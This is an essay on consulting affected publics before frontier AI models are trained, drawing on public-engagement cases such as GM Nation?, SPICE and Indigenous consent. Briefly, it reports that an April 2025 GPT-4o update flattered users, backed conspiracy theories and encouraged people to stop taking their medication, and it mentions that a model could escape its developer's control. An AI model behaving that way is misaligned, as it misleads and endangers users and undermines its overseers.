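# Consulting affected publics before an AI system is built

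## What it means to consult people before a system is built

Early public consultation on an AI system means asking people for their views before the developer starts to train it, while the developer can still change the plan or drop it. Consultation leaves the decision with whoever is asking, unlike consent, which requires people's agreement before the project may go ahead. The affected public is everyone whose interests the system will affect, whether or not they use it. For a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), that could be most people in the world.

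Since the 1980s, well before modern AI, governments and researchers have brought lay people into decisions about new technologies such as genetic engineering. In participatory technology assessment, lay people join experts in an organised study of a technology's consequences, while upstream engagement involves the public when research and design choices are still open. Both are hard to apply to frontier models, because companies develop them largely out of public view and there is no single moment at which anyone "builds" one.

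### How a frontier model comes to exist

The developer first decides to train a new model and chooses its scale, which mostly means how much computing power to use. Technical accounts tend to skip this step. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, starts its list of stages with data. But the decision happens at an identifiable time, because the company must reserve the computing power in advance. EU lawmakers relied on this in recital 112 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon), reasoning that training takes "considerable planning", so a developer can know before training ends how large the model will be. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go further and say the first possible collective decision is whether to develop a system at all.

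Next, staff and contractors collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean the data by removing duplicates and harmful material. They can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The model then learns from the data in the main training run, also called pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

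The run produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers use examples, feedback and written principles to shape the model's behavior. Some companies publish these principles as a "constitution" or "model specification". Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then add other software, such as filters and a chat interface. They may use the system internally before releasing it to customers, and they keep updating it after release. In practice, the stages overlap.

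Outsiders usually first learn of a model at release or shortly before it, after the developer has made all the expensive choices. Sometimes they learn of it during internal use, if the company decides to tell them. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published a chart of the company's progress in pre-training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he wrote that "Labs rarely share this kind of data." The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the last three points on the chart were unreleased internal models from August, September and November. Two weeks earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar curve that also ended in an unreleased model. The public heard about these systems only after they had been trained, and only because the two companies volunteered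 the information.

The law does little to change this. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute archived by AGORA, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it makes the model available to third parties. Internal use does not count as deployment, so large developers only have to send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to a state emergency office, in confidence. The duty to publish covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that in a single training run. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside the rule.

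Regulators can learn about a model before the public does. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk" or the company learns that it will. The notice could therefore come during the training run or even before it. The public gets a list of such models, with trade secrets protected. The US federal government reviews models later in their development. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* described a preview for national security agencies ahead of release, with no power to block. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that by December the administration's practice amounted to approval before release. None of these arrangements informs the public that a training run is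 about to start.

### Degrees of involvement

In 1969 the urban planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation by the organisers at the bottom to control by citizens at the top. She called the middle rungs "tokenism" because people take part without gaining any authority. An essay on the OECD's AI site, *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, applies her ladder to AI. Four degrees of participation are enough to sort most cases.

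The least a developer can do is inform people without asking them anything. For example, the report that California requires includes the model's release date and intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed.

Consulting people means asking for their views while keeping the power to decide. AI companies consult the public when they invite people to say online what rules a chatbot should follow, and then choose which of the answers to use.

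Sharing the decision means that outsiders hold part of the authority. In Malawi, researchers from New York University and local partners are building a voice-based crisis-reporting system designed so that community councils oversee its data practices, updates and deployment decisions. The project is an early experiment and far from a frontier model, but its design gives the councils oversight of decisions that a developer would normally make alone.

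Asking for consent gives people the power to stop the project. The nearest AI example is a hypothetical scenario in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). An organisation holds images that people uploaded to websites and does not know whether their earlier consent covers training a generative AI model, so it requests a "consent assembly". The members, who include people from groups that AI systems have harmed, learn how the training works and what the model could produce, and then deliberate on whether to agree.

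Consultation differs from consent in what happens if the participants say no. The company may carry on after a consultation, but it has to stop under a consent rule. Companies and governments often blur this difference by announcing that they have "engaged stakeholders", which could mean either.

The degree of involvement is a separate matter from the format, since an organiser can make almost any format advisory or binding. Three formats come up again and again:

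- A consensus conference is a Danish format in which a small panel of lay people questions experts in public. The panel then writes a joint report.
- A citizens' assembly is a larger body, often of about 100 residents, whom the organisers choose by lottery and usually balance by age, sex, region and education. Its members learn about an issue, deliberate over several meetings and make recommendations.
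- An alignment assembly gathers public input on how AI models should behave or how society should govern them, usually online. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, has tested the format.

### Two senses of legitimacy

People who argue for consultation often say that it makes a decision legitimate. Legitimacy can mean the right to make decisions that bind others, or it can mean people's belief, true or not, that the decision-maker has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, called perceived legitimacy, but they can't establish whether the decision-maker has the right.

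Public trust and the right to decide can exist without each other. A company might run a popular consultation, ignore the answers, and still be widely trusted on a matter it had no right to settle alone. A regulator with a clear legal mandate might refuse a product that people want and lose their goodwill but keep all of its authority.

Much writing on AI mixes the two senses. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to decide which harms the world should accept, which is a point about who has the right to decide. She then cites polls in which 63% of Americans favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The polls are good evidence of what Americans want, but they don't establish who is entitled to decide, least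 of all for people in other countries.

*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, is closer to the first sense. The institute sees a procedural failure, because affected people lack real influence over decisions, and a structural one, because a handful of companies control the technology with little oversight. Better publicity would not fix either problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that democratic legitimacy also depends on people's ability to revoke their consent later. If that is correct, one round of consultation before training, however well run, could not give a developer a lasting right to proceed.

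### Three reasons for asking early

Advocates of early consultation give three main reasons for it. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI's advice to developers, includes versions of all three. Each reason is a separate claim that needs its own kind of test.

One argument for consulting people before a system is built is that those who bear a risk are owed a say in whether to take it. AI companies themselves warn that their technology could do serious harm to humanity, and most of the people who would be harmed have never agreed to that risk. The claim that they are owed a say is a moral one, so no experiment will confirm it, and "a say" might mean a hearing, a vote or a veto. A sceptic can reply that elected governments already speak for the public on dangerous technologies, and that nobody expects a drug company to poll the country before it starts research. This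 reply is weaker for a model whose risks cross borders, because no single government answers to everyone exposed.

Another reason to consult the public is that people know things developers do not. Partnership on AI gives the example of workers, who can point out threats to jobs and rights that a company automating their work would miss. We can test this by checking whether participants raised something the developer had overlooked and whether the design changed as a result. The benefit is less certain for frontier models, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so before training even the developer cannot say precisely what it is asking people about. A nurse or a teacher may know a great deal about where a system would go wrong in a ward or a classroom, but have little to add on how much computing power to use. Partnership on AI also warns that participants may contradict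 one another so badly that the team cannot tell what to do next.

The third reason is that people may accept a decision more readily if someone asked them first. This is a claim about what people believe, and researchers could test it by comparing how people respond to a decision with and without a consultation behind it. They would need to include people who did not take part, since nearly everyone falls into that group. But asking people and then ignoring their answers could leave a developer less trusted than not asking at all. According to IHRB, residents near proposed data centres often report that companies consulted them but rarely feel that anyone listened.

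The third reason is also hard to reconcile with the first. If people are owed a say, they must be free to refuse the system, but a company that wants acceptance has a motive to ask only questions that will get answers it likes. Critics call this kind of consultation "participation washing".

### What companies ask now

AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave, and according to *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, every major AI lab now holds some form of public consultation. The same essay cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted people on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. Many of these projects involve people early, during design and data collection, but by then the decision to build has already been made. Research on "democratic" input has a similar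 limit. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, researchers commonly ask how the public might shape a model specification or a training objective. In both cases, they take it for granted that there will be a model.

A search of research papers, news and the wider web in December 2026 found no company that had asked the public whether to start a training run. The search was limited and did not cover the companies' own websites, so it may have missed a small or poorly publicised exercise.

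The idea has supporters. OpenAI has called for key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes, as Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity at large and be independent of both the companies and national governments. Meanwhile, the companies have started to discuss limits with one another. Pachocki has proposed that each lab commit not to train past certain levels of capability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Under his proposal, the labs themselves would decide whether to go ahead.

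## Choosing the moment when answers can still change the system

Consulting people early runs into a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, he wrote, when people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

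Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, so many other things depended on cars that cars had become slow and expensive to change.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. He also advised keeping several technical options open, advice that Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think later writers have undervalued. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who really can't predict what will go wrong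 can't tell how much flexibility to pay for. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, since most technologies are partly predictable. For example, people judging the electric car in 1990 could draw on decades of experience with cars.

A developer planning a new frontier model has already trained and sold earlier ones, so a consultation before training can draw on experience with those models, even though new capabilities still surprise developers.

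### GM Nation?

In 2003 Britain held a national debate, called GM Nation?, on whether to let farmers grow genetically modified crops commercially. The controversy was already several years old. The government had begun farm-scale trials of the crops in 1998, and campaigners had attacked the fields. In 2001 an official advisory commission called for an open process to decide whether the trial crops should go on the market, and in July 2002 the government agreed to a debate.

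*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) gives the fullest account of the design. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues were the debate's official evaluators, and they worked unpaid because the organisers had no money for an evaluation. An independent steering board began in November 2002 with nine small workshops, to learn how ordinary people saw the subject before it wrote any materials. Eight of the workshops were for people not already active on the issue. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Six large national meetings drew about 1,000 people, and there were also about 40 regional meetings and, by the contractors' estimate, more than 600 local ones. In all, some 20,000 people attended, and the board received 36,553 completed questionnaires.

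Because anyone could attend the open meetings, the board also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population for ten closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members read about the subject and kept diaries between meetings.

More than half of the participants said that Britain should never introduce GM crops under any circumstances, according to a BBC story reposted in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the steering board's milder conclusion that the general population would prefer caution, with no GM crops until after further trials, firm regulation and proof of benefits to society as well as to producers. The board also found widespread mistrust. Participants suspected the government had already made up its mind and that the debate was "only a camouflage".

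The people who turned up to the debate were more hostile to GM food than the country as a whole. Shortly afterwards, the pollster MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people (Ipsos, *GM Food*). Only 36% opposed GM food, while 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against (GMWatch, *Debates on GM criticised*). But 85% of the sample thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, so activists were not alone in wanting more evidence.

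Critics said the debate came too late. It was too late to change the crops themselves, because companies had already developed them and the government had been testing them in fields for years. Participants could say yes, no or "not yet", but they could not ask for different crops or a different kind of research. *Moving engagement upstream* (2007) warns that public engagement at such a stage may be a token exercise, intentionally or not, because commercial constraints have already settled the important decisions.

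Yet the debate was also held too early to draw on much of the evidence. A House of Commons committee complained that the government's economic review, its scientific review and the results of the farm trials all came out late in the process or after it. The committee's verdict, reposted in GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism*, mostly blamed the government for underfunding the debate and setting "an absurdly tight deadline". The steering board had already had to fight to get the budget doubled and the time extended. Michael Meacher, environment minister until that June, said in an Open University programme that the government hadn't really wanted many people to take part.

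GM Nation? therefore faced both problems in Collingridge's dilemma at once. Rowe and colleagues judged that it had only a minor influence, because the government later based its policy on other concerns, with no clear input from the debate. Better timing alone might not have given it more influence, since a government can ignore early answers just as easily.

### Moving the discussion upstream

*See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, used the GM controversy as one of its main examples in arguing for upstream engagement. It described how British scientists first tried to educate the public, assuming that people objected to new technologies out of ignorance. After the rows over GM crops and "mad cow" disease, scientists and officials turned to dialogue instead. But the dialogue usually covered particular questions at particular stages of research,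 and was often limited to risk.

Wilsdon and Willis thought people also wanted to know who would own a technology, who would benefit from it and what it was for. Researchers and funders can still act on the answers while they are choosing what to work on. After that, people can mostly only comment. By the time of the GM Nation? debate in 2003, companies already owned the crops and had bred them for purposes that participants could not change. Wilsdon and Willis therefore wanted scientists to involve the public much earlier.

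It is hard to know whether a consultation is early enough. Critics cited by Genus and Stirling say that upstream engagement has stayed marginal because organisations make their key commitments elsewhere, often even further upstream. The same criticism could apply to an AI company that contracts for a new data centre and then consults the public about the first model to be trained there. The consultation would come before the training, but the contract would already have made some training run very likely.

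### SPICE and the stage gate

In 2011 British research funders tried something closer to what Wilsdon and Willis had in mind. They were funding SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project on whether particles sprayed high into the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned to test part of the equipment by tethering a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pumping water up to it through a hose. The water would have had no effect on the climate.

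The funders required the test to pass a stage gate, a fixed point at which a project may continue only if it meets stated conditions. The researchers had to show an independent panel that the test was safe and legal. They also had to explain the project's purpose clearly, describe its possible future uses and impacts, and find ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought. When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on safety and legality but asked for more work on the other conditions. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, describe the case in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013).

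Nick Pidgeon, who had also helped to evaluate GM Nation?, led the public dialogue with colleagues. They held workshops with 32 people in three cities and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2013. Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead as research, but very few were fully comfortable with the idea of using particles to deal with climate change.

The funders postponed the test in September 2011 to allow more discussion, while environmental groups campaigned against it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called the test off. His reasons were that there were no rules for geoengineering experiments and that people connected with the project had applied for a patent on related technology, a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

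Most of the people in the workshops would have allowed the test, so the public did not veto it. The gate was valuable because it made the researchers deal with questions about purpose, rules and private interests before they launched anything, when little would be lost by cancelling. The funders could insist on this because they were paying, but a company that pays for its own training run has no public funder to insist on it.

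### Which AI decisions are still open, and when

Environmental law has a timing rule that fits these cases. Article 6(4) of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, requires governments to involve the public early, "when all options are open and effective public participation can take place", and those options include not going ahead at all.

Many projects involve several stages of decisions, so the convention's compliance committee had to work out what "all options" means for them. In a case about a landfill in Lithuania, the committee accepted that the public can help settle some options at one stage and discuss only the remaining ones at the next. Each stage still needs early participation, while its own options are open.

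The convention applies to activities such as power stations and chemical works, not to training runs, and the United States never joined it. But the committee's interpretation suits frontier models well, because decisions about a model close at different times. In the table below, a decision closes when reversing it would waste most of the work or money that depends on it.

| Decision | When it closes | What lay people could change |
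| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to train a model, and how large | When the developer commits the computing power, before training | Whether to go ahead, wait or build something smaller, and on what conditions |
| Which data to use | When the main training run starts | Which sources need permission, and which private or dangerous material to leave out |
| Whether to finish the training run | When the run ends | Very little about the engineering, but they could agree beforehand which warning signs should stop it |
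| Which principles to use in post-training | At the end of each round, though the next round reopens it | How the model handles disputed subjects, personal advice and refusals |
| What to test before staff use the model | When internal use begins | Which harms to look for, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Whether and how to release it | At release. The developer can later withdraw a model it hosts, but can't recall one that others have downloaded | Who gets access, for which uses and with what safeguards |
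| When to correct or withdraw it | Never, while the model is in use | Which problems should force a correction |

A model's behaviour is fairly easy to correct in Collingridge's sense, because repeating post-training costs a developer much less than building a new model. So when AI companies ask the public what principles a chatbot should follow, that particular question does not come too late.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same dilemma to explain the timing of regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too vague for anyone to write good rules, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for mandatory outside testing, and that the government should be able to block a model's release. This would give outsiders real power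 over one decision in the table, but only after the developer has paid for the training. Blocking the release would then be very expensive, and the company would have strong reasons to argue that the tests are wrong.

### How far AI moves during a consultation

GM crops hardly changed between the call for a debate in 2001 and the steering board's report in 2003, but AI models change a great deal in even a few months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software.

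At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. If a citizens' assembly takes eight months from its first briefing to its final report, AI models would be able to complete tasks about 4.7 times as long at the end as at the start. Over an eight-week online exercise, the factor would be about 1.4.

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, that limit would rise to about 126 hours, or more than three working weeks, by the end of an assembly that started at that point. It would rise to about 38 hours by the end of the online exercise.

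The growth rate looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's doubling time were off by 10% either way, the eight-month factor would be between about 4.1 and 5.5. The time horizons are much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that nobody outside METR can yet check.

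A 4.7-fold increase in time horizons on software tasks is enough to make a briefing out of date. If the organisers write it in the first month and don't update it, the members will vote on the basis of old models. They may dismiss as far-fetched something that a new model already does, or spend a weekend on a flaw that developers have since fixed. The increase does not mean that a model is 4.7 times as dangerous or useful, and someone worried about children becoming attached to chatbots learns almost nothing from it.

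The organisers can date every claim about what AI can do and include forecasts from people who disagree. They can also update the members before the final round of deliberation, but evidence that arrives near the end gets less scrutiny, which was one of the complaints about the GM Nation? debate. If the models have changed a lot, the members need another chance to question experts, which lengthens the process again.

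It also helps to ask for recommendations that will last. A judgment such as "This model is safe enough to release" may be useless within months, but a rule such as "If a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, the developer must stop until outsiders have checked its safeguards" could apply to models built later. Questions about who owns a system, who benefits from it and who can stop it also go out of date slowly, so a long assembly should probably spend more of its time on them.

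A shorter process would give the briefing less time to go out of date and would suit companies that fear falling behind competitors while they consult. But it would also give participants less time to learn. The closed groups in GM Nation? had two weeks between meetings to read and think about a technology that had been in the news for years. People who are new to AI may well need longer, and someone who answers an online question in ten minutes is mostly reporting what they already thought.

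### Three speeds at once

In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a three-tier plan that uses fast and slow methods together. She would still prefer the worldwide citizens' assembly that she and Audrey Tang have called for, but she doubts there is time to wait for it.

The fastest tier would be a global online consultation in which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Landemore thinks this could produce an interim draft within months, with a regional breakdown showing where people disagree. Next, participants from around the world would discuss the draft online in real time, helped by AI facilitators, and could correct or replace what the models had written. The slowest tier would consist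 of local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums. These would feed into a global assembly with the power to approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

This approach is attractive because something usable exists at every point. There is at least a draft if AI develops as fast as some researchers fear, and the more careful processes take over if development takes longer.

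Landemore admits that a document based on the users of a few chatbots would have limited legitimacy, but replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women entirely, and that later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. The comparison is not very reassuring here, because those corrections took many decades and nobody can amend a finished training run. She also worries about the models that would summarise people's answers, since their apparent values are often more extreme than those of the average person in surveys around the world, and a handful of companies control them. Her second tier partly addresses this by having people check the models' work.

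The plan is better suited to choosing the principles a model should follow than to deciding whether to build one. It would produce a global "constitution" for AI, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it. No training run would have to wait for it. Even if the fastest tier took only four months, models' time horizons would more than double before anyone saw the draft.

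### Judging a model that does not exist

A sceptic can object that people consulted before training have no model to try, so they depend on scenarios that someone else has written. The developer will tend to describe medical breakthroughs and its critics will describe disasters, and participants may side with whoever tells the better story. The SPICE workshops had a mild version of this problem, since participants were thinking about a planetary cooling system while the researchers were asking about a balloon and a hose.

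The objection is strong for questions about details, because nobody can say in advance whether a chatbot will be irritating or which medical questions it will get wrong. People consulted about such things are likely to guess. The objection is much weaker for questions about purpose, ownership and acceptable risk, which don't depend on those details. SPICE participants could reasonably care where the research was heading even though nobody had built the full system. People can also use the developer's existing models and see how earlier forecasts about them turned out.

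The developer has to decide at the same moment, knowing little more than the public about what the model will do. If that ignorance is a reason for the public to stay out of the decision, it is also a reason for the company not to start. The objection does support showing people several scenarios and asking what limits and conditions they would set, instead of asking for a single prediction of whether the model will be good.

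### Staying accountable after release

Another objection is that early consultation puts the effort in the wrong place, since many problems appear only when large numbers of people use a system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that it was flattering them, supporting conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. It had not spotted the problem before release, and an assembly held before the model was trained would almost certainly not have spotted it either.

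The case is the main example in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, which proposes a permanent system for such complaints. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a specific bad experience. An administrator, which might be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body, would combine the reports over time and act when they formed a pattern. American health agencies already do this with vaccines, investigating when one kind of side effect turns up unusually often. According to the paper, no known mainstream system does the same for AI. Complaints on social media are a poor substitute because they mostly reveal problems that are funny or shocking enough to spread. A fault that affects a small group of patients or loan applicants could go unnoticed for a long time.

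Early participation can weaken accountability after release. According to *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, participatory projects often dissolve once a system launches, and control returns to whoever built or commissioned it. The organisation can then cite the earlier consultation as justification, although the people it consulted no longer have any say.

These are good reasons to continue consulting people after release, but not to wait until then to start. User reports can get a bad update withdrawn, but they can't prevent harm that happens while a company is using a model internally, and they come too late for an accident that nobody can reverse. A developer also can't learn from them whether people wanted the system in the first place. A group that meets before training could help prepare the reporting system by deciding which kinds of harm should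 force the developer to withdraw a model, how many reports are enough, and who outside the company gets to see them.

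## Asking how to build it or whether to build it

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology, "not whether it should exist at all". Asking whether to build it, and accepting a no, would mean seeking everyone's consent. What that would involve is hard to say, because the familiar idea of consent comes from medicine, where a doctor deals with one patient at a time.

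### Why everyone can't have a veto

Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks and the alternatives, and the patient decides. This works because the patient bears nearly all of the risk. If one patient refuses, the next can still have the operation. But a model that could help someone start an epidemic, or that could escape its developer's control, puts everyone at risk, so the developer can't limit the risk to people who agree to it.

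Suppose the developer needed everyone's agreement. If each person would agree with probability p, and people decide independently, the chance that all n of them agree is p^n. Say p is 99.9%, which is far more support than any real project gets. The chance that everyone agrees is then about 37% for 1,000 people, 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 people, and 3 × 10^-435 for a million people.

People influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. But there would still be an average of 1,000 refusals per million people, and a single refusal is enough to stop the project. A veto can also hurt people. If the model would have helped to cure a disease, one person's refusal deprives patients of the cure without anyone asking for their consent.

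The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that medical consent does not transfer to engineering projects and other decisions about whole groups. We often can't say exactly who is affected, and giving every affected person a veto is unrealistic. Hansson's more important objection was that people asked for consent can only accept or reject a plan someone else has already made, when they could have helped to shape it.

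A yes-or-no question about a training run leaves out options such as building a smaller model, waiting a year, or going ahead under outside supervision. It is better to ask people under what conditions, if any, they would accept the run. They must be allowed to answer "none", or the company is only asking how to build the model, not whether to build it.

If we all had an absolute right not to be put at risk without our agreement, nobody could do anything, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Anyone who drives to work could hit a pedestrian. In their survey of the field, *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), the philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis". The obvious alternative, allowing a risk whenever the total benefits exceed the total harms, would let a company put all of the danger on one group and give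 all of the benefits to another.

Hansson proposed a middle way in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept other people's driving because they also travel by car, or at least eat food delivered by lorry. It is much less clear that frontier AI passes this test. A few companies impose the risk on everyone else, who impose nothing comparable in return. Many people benefit from AI models, but a fair system would need some way to ensure that the benefits reach the people who bear the risk.

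### What could stand in for individual consent

The simplest substitute is a vote. Everyone counts equally and the result is clear, but the majority can impose a risk on the minority. If 99.9% of the world's eight billion people voted for a project, they would still overrule eight million. Requiring a larger majority protects more of the people who object, but it lets a smaller group block something that nearly everyone wants.

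Elected representatives can study a plan for months, amend it and bargain over conditions, and voters can remove them later. But people choose a representative on dozens of issues at once, so winning an election is weak evidence that voters consent to any particular risk. Representatives also answer only to their own voters, and even those voters may not trust them on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 39% of American adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI.

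Hypothetical consent means that people would agree if they were reasonable and well informed. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to its use in political argument, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". People aren't bound by an agreement they might have made but didn't. A developer can also easily imagine a reasonable public that shares its own optimism.

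Reasonable people may disagree about whether to take a gamble. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could accept a risk of catastrophe that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and neither would be mistaken. Hayenhjelm and Wolff think that theories based on what people could reasonably accept have particular trouble with new risks that affect huge numbers of people.

The last substitute is compensation. A company can pay people for noise, higher electricity bills or lost jobs, but it can't pay someone who has died, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no company left to pay. Offering money can also make people less willing to accept a project. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports a survey of residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for nuclear waste. About 51% were willing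 to accept the site, but only about 25% were willing when the researchers asked again and offered compensation. The economists argued that many residents had seen accepting the waste as a civic duty, and that the payment weakened this motive.

Of these substitutes, only a vote and a decision by representatives allow anyone to actually say no.

### Free, prior and informed consent

International law includes a form of group consent, which Indigenous peoples fought for after governments and companies repeatedly dammed, mined and logged their land without asking. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls it free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means without threats, bribes or manipulation. "Prior" means well before anyone authorises the project or starts work. "Informed" means people get a full account of the project, including its risks, in a form they can use.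 The group then decides as a whole through its own institutions, and it can refuse or set conditions.

Article 32 of the declaration applies this to projects that affect Indigenous lands and resources, and article 29 applies it to storing hazardous materials there. This avoids the problem of needing every person to agree, because the group gives one answer, reached in its own way, and its members don't each have a veto.

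The declaration isn't binding in itself, and governments disagree about how much it requires. Some read it as requiring them to seek consent in good faith but allowing them to proceed without it. Many Indigenous organisations say that if a project can go ahead after people refuse consent, the process is only a consultation.

### Two communities that were asked first, and one that wasn't

In 2016, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt went to public meetings on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands where Lyme disease is common. Ticks often pick up the infection from white-footed mice. Esvelt proposed engineering immune mice that would pass their immunity to their offspring, so that fewer ticks would become infected. His team had not yet made any. He told the islanders that they would decide whether to release the mice, and that he would drop the project if they didn't want it.

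The project, Mice Against Ticks, set up steering committees of residents. The islanders helped choose which kind of immunity to pursue. They also preferred mice that carried only DNA from their own species, and the researchers adopted that aim. This ruled out a gene drive, a technique that makes an engineered gene spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would. The islanders therefore changed how the scientists would do the work and kept the power to reject the project entirely. As of 2025, the team had released no mice on either island, and the residents had not yet had to make the final decision.

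In 1998 a Canadian federal panel concluded that burying nuclear waste deep in rock was technically safe enough at the conceptual stage, but that the plan didn't have broad public support. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear companies fund, began its search for a site by inviting communities to volunteer. Twenty-two came forward to learn more, and they could withdraw at any time until they signed a final agreement.

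By 2024 two candidate areas were left, both in Ontario. In the municipality of South Bruce, a narrow majority of voters (51.2%) supported hosting the site. In the town of Ignace, about 77% of participants in a local poll were in favour, and the council agreed. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose territory is near Ignace, also voted to go on to the next stage. The organisation chose the Ignace area in November 2024.

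The Wabigoon Lake nation said it had voted only to begin detailed studies, not to approve the project, and it planned its own assessment. So the community gave its consent one stage at a time. But even with a fixed physical site, there was a dispute over whose territory was affected. The neighbouring Eagle Lake First Nation went to court, arguing that the site was on its territory too and that the organisation had wrongly left it out.

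The third case is SCoPEx, a Harvard University experiment on cooling the Earth. Like the British SPICE project, it involved a balloon, but the researchers hoped eventually to release a small amount of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. They planned a first flight near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021, only to test the equipment, without releasing anything.

The Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and part of Russia, objected in February 2021 with Swedish environmental groups. They complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or the wider Swedish public. They also objected to the technology itself, saying it carried catastrophic risks and would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

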